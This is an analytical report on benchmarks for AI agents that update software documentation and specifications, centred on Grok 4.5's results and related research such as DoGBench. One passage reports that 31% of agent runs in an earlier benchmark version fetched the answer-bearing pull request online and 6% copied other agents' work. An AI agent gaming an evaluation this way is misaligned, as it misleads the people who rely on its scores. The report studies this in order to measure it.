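Family bias also appears in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. If the pattern extends to Grok, a judge from SpaceXAI would favor Grok 4.5, while one from OpenAI or Anthropic would favor that company's entries.

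A checklist only partly solves the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own family's output even on pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. The bias was much weaker than when judges chose between two answers, and using several judges reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and that GPT and Claude judges still favored models from their own families after controlling for length. In a specification test, a judge that favors longer answers might reward a model for rewriting whole paragraphs when the commit required changing one number.

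### When a small test is the better guide

A small test on real work is imprecise, but it can predict a model's usefulness better than a large artificial one. Bowyer and colleagues observe that many large benchmarks consist of fairly simple questions unlike the work people give to models. Realistic tasks with carefully checked answers are expensive to produce, so tests that use them tend to be small. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labeled by law students and reviewed by lawyers, cost an estimated $2 million. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers of 36 open-source projects each spent more than 40 hours on its benchmark.

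The small test is better only if the artificial tasks are different enough from the real ones. Suppose a company wants to know the gap between two models on its own specifications. With 500 artificial tasks, the standard error of the gap might be only 1.8 points, but the gap on those tasks may differ from the gap on the company's work. If that difference is more than about 6 points, 46 representative commits will give a better estimate on average, despite their standard error of 5.9 points. Otherwise, the large test is better.

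This calculation assumes that the 46 commits resemble the company's own, that the models have not seen the answers and that the grading is sound. A company that builds ordinary Laravel applications could reasonably give HighWalk some weight if the benchmark's commits came from similar applications. It would learn more by testing the models on its own recent commits, which are certain to be relevant and may never have been public. Osmani warned at Grok 4.5's launch that benchmark results can differ from results on a team's own work.

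A small private test works best for a narrow decision, such as whether to replace the current model with a particular new one. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for choosing a small set of coding tasks, restricts its score to this purpose. The firm would compare two models, chosen in advance, on the same tasks, so it would avoid most of the problem of picking a model from a long list because it came first by luck.

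Wang argues that if tests keep getting smaller and harder, each task needs to yield more information than a pass or a fail. This is practical with 46 commits because one person can read every edit and note how serious each mistake is.

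## Experiments on keeping documentation in step with code

Several research groups have tested language models on tasks similar to HighWalk's and published their methods and results. None of the academic experiments included Grok 4.5, but they measure how often capable models fail at these tasks and which parts cause the failures.

Early studies dealt with single comments and exact names. In *Learning to Update Natural Language Comments Based on Code Changes* (2020), Panthaplackel, Nie and colleagues trained a small neural network to correct the line in a Java comment that describes what a function returns. Its output matched the developers' new comment exactly in 18.4% of the test cases. Ten people with Java experience then chose among suggestions from this network and two other methods. In 55% of cases they rejected every suggestion, often because the old comment was still correct. In *Detecting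 Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022), Tan, Wagner and Treude searched documents for names that had disappeared from the code. They found at least one in 28.9% of the most popular projects on GitHub. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) describes a tool by the same researchers that runs this search on every pull request. The tool can find a reference to a deleted function, but not an outdated number in the documentation.

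Since then, most researchers have turned to large language models, and some have moved from updating one-line comments to updating whole user guides. Newer tests also include code changes that don't require any edits to the documentation.

### Updating one description at a time

A docstring is a short description that programmers write inside a Python function. For *CoDocBench*, Pai, Devanbu and Ahmed (2025) collected 4,573 cases in which developers of popular Python projects changed a function and its docstring in the same commit. They gave two 2024 models, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B and Mistral's Mixtral 8×22B, the old function, its docstring and the new function, and asked for a new docstring.

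Pai and colleagues graded the answers by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the developers' new docstring than to the old one. Mixtral did best, with 1,311 correct answers out of 2,273, or 58%. Llama's best result was 48%. Both models did better when also given the commit message and details such as the project's name and the file's location, which gave Llama 86 more correct answers. If HighWalk's operator withheld the commit messages, the task may have been harder.

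Edit distance is a rough measure of whether a docstring is true. Like other comparisons with a reference text, it can penalize correct answers that are worded differently, and it can also reward false ones. If the old text is "expires after 60 minutes" and the new text is "expires after 30 minutes", the answer "expires after 3 minutes" is one character away from the new text and two from the old, so it would count as right. Every case in the test also required a change, so a model could not lose marks for editing a docstring that was already correct.

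*DocSync* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) added a critic, a step in which a model checks each draft against the code and sends back objections. The test used a small model, Phi-3 Mini, and 32 Python functions. The critic raised the average grade from an LLM judge from 3.25 to 3.44 out of 5, which could easily be chance with so few functions. Some of the remaining errors were invented details, such as a setting that the code did not have. In others, the model dropped most of a long description and kept only the summary.

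Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy produced their outdated docstrings by deleting everything after the first sentence. This left the old text incomplete but not false, so the experiment tested filling gaps more than correcting errors. The results also support the case against grading by similarity to a reference text, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included as an upper bound, received the highest grade from the judge but the lowest score on BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share.

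### Deciding whether a change needs an edit

Outdated instructions can cause a lot of unnecessary work. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, which broke in 2023 after a change at YouTube. The developers fixed the fault within a day, but the update command in the program's README, its introductory document, still installed the old version. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problems users reported were about this fault.

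Only 0.8% of the 4.4 million pull requests that Gao and colleagues examined included a change to the README. For their experiment, they selected 25,511 pull requests from 714 popular projects in nine languages. Developers had updated the README in 10,702 of these. Three models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to decide whether each pull request required a README update and identify the affected paragraphs. The models did not write the new text.

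Gao and colleagues first asked Qwen the whole question in a single prompt. They then split the work into steps, in which the model discards irrelevant pull requests, fetches more of the code changes if needed and reviews its own recommendation. The table applies Qwen's results to 10,000 pull requests, 100 of which require an update.

| Method | Updates found | Updates missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
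| Single prompt | 77 | 23 | about 2,970 |
| Several steps | 50 | 50 | about 130 |

About 3% of the alerts would be correct with the single prompt, compared with 28% with several steps, the best result in the study. That may be good enough for a tool that reminds a developer to check a paragraph, but it misses half of the updates.

Some of the model's apparent false alarms were correct. Gao and colleagues examined 163 cases in which the model recommended an update, the developers did not make one, and somebody edited the same section within the following month. In 25 cases the later edit made the recommended correction, and in 10 the README was still outdated. A benchmark that uses the developers' edits as its answer key would count all 35 recommendations as errors.

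When Qwen correctly recommended an update, it identified 68% of the paragraphs that the developers had edited. Gao and colleagues studied 200 cases in which the models missed a paragraph. In about a third of these, the models lacked information, for example because the description of the change was vague. Around four in ten involved edits that the code change did not explain, such as corrected typos. In most of the others, the new text could reasonably have gone in more than one place.

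In the first step, Gemma caught 69% of the necessary updates when it received a description of the change, the commit messages and the names of the changed files. When it also received the diffs, it caught 80%, but it wrongly flagged 49% of the pull requests that needed no update, up from 16%. The model seems to have treated some minor details in the diffs as omissions from the README.

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, found the same tendency when they asked a language model to compare functions with their documentation. With ordinary prompts, the model flagged more than 90% of the functions as inconsistent, partly because short descriptions leave things out. A method that focused on incorrect statements reduced the share of functions flagged from 98% to 14% and raised the F1 score from 0.22 to 0.77.

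Detecting outdated comments may not require a large model. Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, trained CodeT5+, a fairly small model, to detect them from structured diffs. It achieved an F1 score 4% to 11% higher than larger models trained for the same task, including Qwen2.5-Coder. *CCISolver* (2025) describes a system that uses a small model to find outdated comments and a large one only to rewrite them, which saves money when most comments are still correct.

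### A test of the whole job

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to HighWalk. It uses 292 tasks from the histories of open-source projects, including Mautic, a marketing program written in PHP. In each task, an agent receives the code and user documentation from before a change, plus either a diff or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The agent should edit the documentation in 205 tasks and leave it unchanged in the other 87.

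Each task has a checklist of what the new text must contain, with 16 criteria on average. An LLM judge marks each criterion as a pass or a fail, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of the 330 criteria checked. An edit with a critical defect, such as a false statement about what the software does, cannot score more than 60 out of 100. The overall score is the harmonic mean, as in F1, of the average score for edits and the share of tasks requiring no edit in which the agent made none.

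Liu and colleagues tested seven models in coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These are the results on the 117 tasks whose checklists they kept private:

| Model | Overall score | Average edit score | Left correct documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 49% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60% |
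| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 29% |

GPT-5.5 had the second-best score for edits but came last overall, because it edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 tasks that required no change. If every task had required an update, it would have come second. First place on HighWalk could therefore depend on how many of the 46 commits require no edit. GPT-5.6 Sol would have come first if it had left the documentation unchanged in one more task.

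Liu and colleagues estimate that in ordinary development, about six pull requests need no documentation update for every one that does. If the agents made errors at the same rates on ordinary pull requests, reviewers would have to check more than four unnecessary edits from GPT-5.5 for each necessary one, and about one from Claude Opus 4.8.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Each agent attempted each task only once. Some of the leave-alone tasks may be mislabeled, because the only evidence that no update was needed is that nobody made one within 90 days. GPT-5.6 Sol did the research for the checklists, which could have favored its own edits, although a model from another family reviewed them. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, which sells documentation agents and may benefit from evidence that general-purpose agents do poorly.

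Liu and colleagues also audited an earlier version of the benchmark and found that 31% of the runs had retrieved the original pull request, which contained the answers, from the internet. Another 6% had copied from other agents' work on the same computer. They then cut off network access, except to the companies that run the models. An agent with web access could look up Laravel's published documentation in the same way. Memory from training seems to have mattered less. Four models scored slightly lower on tasks from after their training data ended, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

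### Damage over many edits

If HighWalk applies its commits in sequence, each model has to edit the same specification up to 46 times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage a long series of edits does. Models received pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting a list of expenses into one file per category and then merging the files in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference is an error. The documents came from 52 fields, and each test consisted of ten pairs, or 20 edits.

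All 19 models damaged the documents. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of about 25% of the content by the end. Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, lost 41%. The errors were serious but few, so a reader skimming the document could easily miss them. The models did much better on Python code, which 17 of 19 preserved almost perfectly.

Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. A test that treats commits as separate tasks could therefore rank models differently from one that applies them in sequence.

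These losses probably overstate the damage that specification updates would cause, because Laban and colleagues chose edits that reorganize a whole document, while a typical commit affects a few sentences. In principle, a harness that lets the model replace only those sentences would protect the rest. But when the researchers gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models lost another 6 points on average. They often rewrote whole files instead of making small changes.

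People may not catch the errors later. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), a study of developers who write specifications for coding agents to follow, found that specifications became outdated as the code changed. Most of these developers read the specifications only in part or left the review to agents. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that when an agent changes a file without documenting the change, developers and agents are much less likely to document that file later. Such files also need more fixes afterwards, though this does not prove that missing documentation causes the faults, since hurried work could explain both.

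### Judging a design before the code exists

*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in a specification before anyone writes the code. It uses proposals for major changes to five open-source projects, including Rust, a programming language, and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. Developers in these projects publish their design proposals, and experienced maintainers criticize them. The agent receives the first version of a proposal, the project's code at that time and all earlier proposals with their discussions. It then lists omissions, ambiguities, contradictions and mistaken assumptions.

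An agent earns credit for each flaw on its list that people also raised in the original discussion. It may list about 25% more flaws than they did. The best agent, GPT-5.4, scored 44.4% when the flaws that a panel of language models considered most important counted double. All the agents did worse on the less important flaws, and the panel agreed less about those.

An agent loses no points for unfounded objections. If reviewers raised ten flaws of equal weight and an agent listed 13, five of which matched, it would score 50% whether the other eight were valuable or nonsense. Hamblin and colleagues chose this rule because the original reviewers may have overlooked real problems. The score is closer to recall than to precision. GPT-5.4 was also one of the two judges of which flaws matched, but a match needed three of four votes and GPT-5.4 had only two.

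Reviewing a proposal is similar to updating a specification because in both, the agent has to compare prose with code without a failed test to point to the error. In the online shop, noticing that a lockout can now outlast a customer's basket takes the same kind of reasoning as noticing that a proposed feature conflicts with an existing one. Running the shop's code would show that the lockout works, but not that a sentence about baskets is now false.

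The two tasks differ in what makes an answer correct. When a model updates a specification after a commit, the code already exists and normally determines what the document should contain. A proposal describes unwritten code, so whether something is a flaw depends partly on the maintainers' priorities. For example, Rust's maintainers are strict about memory safety, while React's care more about keeping the interface stable for programmers. SpecBench also does not yet ask agents to correct the proposals, though Hamblin and colleagues plan to add this. A high SpecBench score would be weak evidence that a model can update specifications accurately, but it might show that the model can recognize when a commit has caused a problem.

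### Falconer's Docs-bench

Falconer, the documentation company that recommended Grok 4.5 as good value, runs its own test, Docs-bench. Its July 2026 article describes a comparison of Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro. Each model uses Spark, Falconer's documentation generator, to write a complete set of documents for a code base, and another Falconer product, Knowledge Health, grades them. Using the same code, prompts and grader for every model makes the comparison fairer.

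Falconer's article describes the grading in two ways. In one place, it says Knowledge Health measures accuracy, coverage, freshness and whether claims have citations. In another, it lists the checks behind Docs-bench as coherence, coverage, freshness and density, leaving out accuracy, which matters most in a specification. The article gives no scores.

Docs-bench is also a poor guide to how well models update documents. Falconer calls generating documents "the easy half" of the work and says a score must reward documents that stay correct. But the procedure it describes ends once Knowledge Health has graded the new documents. There is no later code commit, so the models never have to find a sentence that has become false or leave a correct one alone.

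Falconer has little obvious reason to favor one model over another, since every model runs through its software. It does have an interest in the method, because a benchmark that uses the grader to measure documentation quality helps sell the grader. Falconer advertises it on its *Knowledge Health* page as a product that finds outdated pages and passes them to Falconer to fix.

### Which part is hardest

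In all the studies, models edited too readily when simply told to look for outdated text. Stricter prompts and review steps reduce this, but the model may then miss more necessary updates. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the extra steps eliminated more than 95% of the incorrect flags and about a third of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the model least prone to unnecessary edits in DoGBench, but it made no edit in 21% of the tasks that required one.

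Writing the new text caused the most errors in DoGBench. Liu and colleagues examined 1,267 edits and found that 45.5% left out something readers needed to complete their task, such as a step or a way to recover from an error. Such omissions would matter less in a specification that only states what the software does. Another 36.6% contained a technical inaccuracy, which would matter just as much in a specification. Only 6.1% contained invented features. More often, the agent described a real feature too broadly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, uses a new method by default for both installations and upgrades, but software installed with version 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade unless the user changes it.

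In 30% of the edits, the agent stopped searching too soon, after finding one plausible page to change. Agents could also miss outdated text on a page they edited. When a change to the version-control program Jujutsu altered what three functions return, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected two of the descriptions on a page but left the third outdated.

Many of the writing errors arose when the agent made a plausible assumption instead of reading the code or test that would have settled a question. This happened in a third of the edits. More computation does not automatically solve the problem, since Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how difficult a task was and how much work an agent did on it. Some agents stopped investigating early and then spent a long time polishing an incomplete answer.

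## How Grok 4.5 did on other tests

Grok 4.5 scored close to the leading models on most of the tests that outside companies published at its release, and it came first on a few. None of these tests involved correcting a document after a code change, though some are closer to that task than others.

### Results by tester

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) on 8 July 2026, the day of the release. Snorkel AI, which sells expert-made data for training and testing AI models, published *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) the same day. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* has no date. Vals AI also tested the model on release day, but the ranks in the table are from October and so include later models. Cognition published its FrontierCode results a month before the release, so Grok 4.5 has no score there.

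| Test | What it asks for | Score | Rank | Harness | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Office work, coding, science, general knowledge | 54 | 4th | Not stated | 8 July |
| Coding Agent Index (Artificial Analysis) | Software tasks, questions about code | 76 | 3rd | Grok Build | 8 July |
| APEX-SWE (Mercor) | Building and debugging software | 51.2% | 2nd | Not stated | Undated |
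| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Banking, law and consulting work | 34.2% | 7th | Not stated | Undated |
| GDPval+ (Snorkel AI) | Workplace documents, spreadsheets and presentations | 29% | 1st of 3 | Grok Build | 8 July |
| Vals Index (Vals AI) | A combination of several tests | 44.7% | 37th of 45 | Not stated | October |
| SkillsBench (Vals AI) | Using packaged instructions for particular jobs | 66.0% | 2nd of 35 | Not stated | October |
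| FrontierCode (Cognition) | Code that a project's maintainers would accept | None | None | None | 8 June |

That summer, the Intelligence Index combined nine tests, ranging from advanced science questions to customer service for a bank. *SpaceXAI*, Artificial Analysis' page about that company's models, lists them. Grok 4.5 scored 16 points more on the index than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, and came behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

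Mercor's APEX-SWE has two halves, Integration and Observability. Grok 4.5 passed 65.0% of the Integration tasks, the highest score of any model, and 37.3% of the Observability tasks, which put it third. Its overall score was 51.2%, plus or minus 6 points.

GDPval+ is a much larger test, with about 2,000 tasks from many occupations. Experts wrote each task and a checklist for grading it, and an answer passes only if an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives it full marks. GPT-5.5 passed 22% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21%. With this many tasks, the standard error of each score is about one percentage point, so luck in the choice of tasks cannot explain Grok 4.5's seven-point lead.

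A good result for Grok 4.5 on one test doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. Vals AI ran it at the same reasoning effort on every test, but the model's ranks range from second of 35 to 83rd of 93. Models released later have pushed some of these ranks down, but they cannot account for such a wide spread.

### The tests closest to updating a specification

In SWE-Atlas QnA, one part of the Coding Agent Index, agents answer questions about a code base, which requires them to read the code and describe in prose what it does. That is half of the work of updating a specification, but the test doesn't cover the other half, which is finding the old sentences that are now false. Artificial Analysis reports that Grok 4.5 did particularly well on another part of the index, Terminal-Bench, which tests how agents work in a command-line terminal.

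FrontierCode tests whether a model can edit code without changing more than it needs to, a skill that updating a spec also requires. It also checks whether the change works, but a working change can still fail if it is too broad.

One of its tasks also requires finding every affected passage. The agent has to write a new function for printing warnings and use it everywhere the program prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see no difference today, but if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. Cognition counts this as a failure. A model that corrects "expires after 60 minutes" in a spec but overlooks "within the hour" makes a similar mistake.

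Grok 4.5 had partial success with professional documents in the legal tasks of APEX-Agents, passing 25.4% of them with an average score of 52.2%. If a pass means full marks, it averaged only about 36% on the tasks it failed. This suggests a less encouraging result than Mercor's conclusion that the model completes most of each legal task and then doesn't finish.

Another result bears on false edits. AA-Omniscience, one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. For every 100 questions, the results work out as follows:

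| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

On questions that test memory, Grok 4.5 answers more correctly than its predecessor but also guesses more often. When updating a spec, a model that guesses might write "per account" when the diff doesn't show who a limit applies to. This evidence is indirect, because a model updating a spec has the diff and may be able to look up the rest.

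### Harness

On the Coding Agent Index, each leading model ran in its own company's harness: Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. The index therefore ranks each model and harness as a pair, which is useful to customers who will buy both but less useful to those who want to run Grok 4.5 in another tool. Osmani said at the launch that Grok 4.5's results looked "a little softer" in neutral harnesses, which are not built by the model's maker.

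Snorkel AI ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build at SpaceXAI's request, and ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Stirrup, an agent tuned for this kind of task. It had found that both rivals did better in Stirrup than in their own companies' agents, so using Stirrup does not seem to have put them at a disadvantage. But Snorkel AI did not report running all three models in the same agent, so some of Grok 4.5's seven-point lead may be due to Grok Build.

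On 30 November 2026, SpaceX renamed Cursor's code editor Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The terminal tool that already had that name looks the same but now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Anyone who installs Grok Build today to repeat the July tests will therefore be using different software.

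Laravel measured how much such surroundings matter in the first round of its own benchmark. It ran six models with and without Boost, the package that gives agents information about a Laravel application. The table shows how many of the 315 checks each model passed.

| Model | Without Boost | With Boost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 313 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 298 | 313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 296 | 297 |
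| Claude Opus 4.6 | 275 | 301 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 270 | 298 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 267 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third without Boost and fifth with it. Its score rose slightly with Boost, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each gained more than 25 checks and overtook it. Some of this could be chance, since results changed noticeably when Laravel repeated a task. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 7 of 19 checks on its first try at one task and 17 on its second. Still, if HighWalk's operator gave the models Laravel's documentation, they could rank differently than they would without it.

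### Reasoning effort

More reasoning usually improves a model's score slightly but makes it much more expensive to run. Mercor tested GPT-5.6 Sol on APEX-Agents at two reasoning levels. At xHigh it scored 37.7%, just behind GPT-5.5's 38.5% at the same level. At max it scored 39.8%, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5, but it used at least 2.4 times as many tokens. The same 2.1-point gain would have moved GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 33.7%, past Grok 4.5.

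Benchmark operators choose effort levels differently. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level the model offers and reports the average from the best level. This slightly favors models with more levels, because each level is another chance to get a high average by luck. Kryukov and Petrov ran every model in their Rails benchmark at the default level set by its company.

Grok 4.5's default effort level is also the highest that SpaceXAI's documentation lists, although Mercor labels its run of the model "xHigh", which is not on that list. A benchmark that uses default settings would therefore run Grok 4.5 at full effort, but would run any rival with a lower default below its maximum. If HighWalk's operator used the defaults, this could have helped Grok 4.5 take first place.

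Extra effort does not always raise a model's score. On an Artificial Analysis page from late September, Grok 4.7 scores 46 at both high and xhigh effort, but the average task cost 37% more at xhigh ($3.74, compared with $2.73 at high).

### Cost per task

Grok 4.5's strongest claim in July was its cost. Artificial Analysis measured these averages for the three leaders on the Coding Agent Index:

| Model and harness | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
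|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | $11.80 | 7.2 million |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $5.07 | 6.2 million |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | $2.49 | 1.9 million |

At these rates, 46 tasks would cost about $543 with Claude Fable 5, $233 with GPT-5.5 and $115 with Grok 4.5, which placed third by score.

Artificial Analysis attributes the saving to Grok 4.5's low prices and low token use. Token use seems to matter more in the comparison with GPT-5.5, which cost about 82 cents per million tokens in this test, while Grok 4.5 cost about $1.31 despite its lower list price. A larger share of GPT-5.5's tokens were probably stored input that it reread at a discount. Grok 4.5's advantage on spec updates would then depend on whether it also works through a document in few steps and still finds all the affected passages, since an agent can save tokens by stopping its search too soon.

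A ranking that accounts for cost also depends on how much an error costs to fix. If a missed update takes a developer an hour to trace, saving a few dollars per commit is trivial. The saving matters more to a company that runs an agent on thousands of commits, most of which require no edit.

### Tests on web frameworks

Neither of the two framework benchmarks has a published result for Grok 4.5.

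Laravel's benchmark is the closest in subject to HighWalk. Its 17 tasks include adding pages to a site, sending notifications, handling file uploads and letting users log in through GitHub. For each task, the agent builds the feature in a bare Laravel application. Laravel then runs the application, sends it requests and checks the responses. It also checks whether the code follows some of the framework's conventions, such as whether a new component builds on the right parent.

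Grok was not among the first six models. Laravel named GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Gemini 3 among the models that scored at or near 100% by July, but did not name Grok. Grok 4.5 might well have scored as high as the others.

Laravel found much larger differences in efficiency. One model can use ten or even a hundred times as many tokens as another on the same task and get nearly the same result.

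In the Rails benchmark, Kryukov and Petrov tested Grok 4.6, which users had requested more than any other model. It completed 52 of 63 runs, or 83%, at a total cost of $49. It placed fifth of 12 models, one run behind GPT-5.6 Sol and six behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Kryukov and Petrov estimate the noise in these scores at 5 points either way, so Grok 4.6 could as easily rank a place or two higher or lower.

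In the published run records, Claude Fable 5 had usually looked in the wrong place when it failed, and only a quarter of its failed runs touched the files that needed the fix. The GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failures but fixed them incorrectly. Each model failed only a few times, so this pattern may not hold up. If it does carry over to documents, a model like Claude Fable 5 would miss more updates, and a reviewer would have to search the rest of the spec for them. A model like GPT-5.6 would put the wrong facts in the right sentences, so the reviewer would have to check its edits.

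### Why passing code tests is not enough

A code test runs a program and checks what it does, but doesn't check whether the specification is accurate. The online shop could pass every test while the specification's sentence about baskets was still false.

Laravel's tasks also start from an almost empty application, so the agent has no old text to keep accurate and little existing behavior to misunderstand. It succeeds by adding to the application, while a spec update often calls for very few changes.

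Tests give agents feedback on code that they don't get on prose. Kryukov and Petrov found that most models ran the application's tests three to six times per run, and GLM 5.3 ran them about 20 times. Each failure shows the agent that something is still wrong and often points to the line. With a spec, the agent has to decide for itself when it has searched enough.

Even for code, passing tests is a limited measure of quality. Laravel gives the example of a controller (the part of an application that handles requests) that passes every test but ignores the framework's standard ways of checking input and querying the database. Laravel's developers would not call this good code.

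GPT-5.5 was level with Grok 4.5 near the top of the Coding Agent Index, but it came last in DoGBench, which tests documentation updates, because it edited so many documents that were already correct. Code tests seldom penalize such edits. Grok 4.5's coding scores are therefore good evidence that it can understand a diff, which it must do before it can correct a spec, but they don't show much about whether it would leave correct sentences alone.

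### Rivals and successors since July

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 alongside GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol (59) and Terra (55), scored higher than Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index, as did Kimi K3 (57). Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on 8 July, but by 17 July at least six models were ahead of it.

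Which models Grok 4.5 beat therefore depends heavily on the date of HighWalk's test. If the test took place in the second week of July, Grok 4.5 might have beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. By the end of the month, it could also have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, provided that the operator included them.

SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.5 within five weeks. When Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5 with 62. Input and output token prices stayed the same, but the average task cost 84 cents, up from the 31 cents Artificial Analysis had measured for Grok 4.5 in July, so customers who upgraded could pay considerably more for the same work.

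Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger model that trained for longer on harder tasks, many of which take hours, and that checks its own work more carefully. That last improvement could help with specifications, if it extends to prose. These are some of the company's own comparisons:

| Test | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
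|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

In SpaceXAI's comparison of seven benchmarks, Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Claude Fable 5.1 on three. SpaceXAI chose which benchmarks to show, and the effort levels varied, even among Grok 4.7's own scores.

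Terminal-Bench results show how fast models are improving and how quickly a test can go out of date. Grok 4.5 scores 81.6% on version 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis, but 10.6% on version 4.0, which is much harder. On version 4.0, SpaceXAI reports about twice that score for Grok 4.6 and about four times that score for Grok 4.7.

Index scores from different months are not comparable. Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests between August, when Grok 4.6 scored 61, and September, when Grok 4.7 scored 46. The index now uses tasks such as long office projects and automated business processes, on which all models score lower.

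As of early December, Artificial Analysis labels Grok 4.5 "deprecated", tests its speed and price less often, and suggests Grok 4.6 instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of both its main indices, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November.

No newer HighWalk ranking appears to have been published, and SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.7 does not mention the benchmark. It is unknown whether Grok 4.7 or any of these rivals would do better on the same 46 commits. A newer model might not, since success on them may depend more on restraint than on the coding ability that developers have worked hardest to improve.
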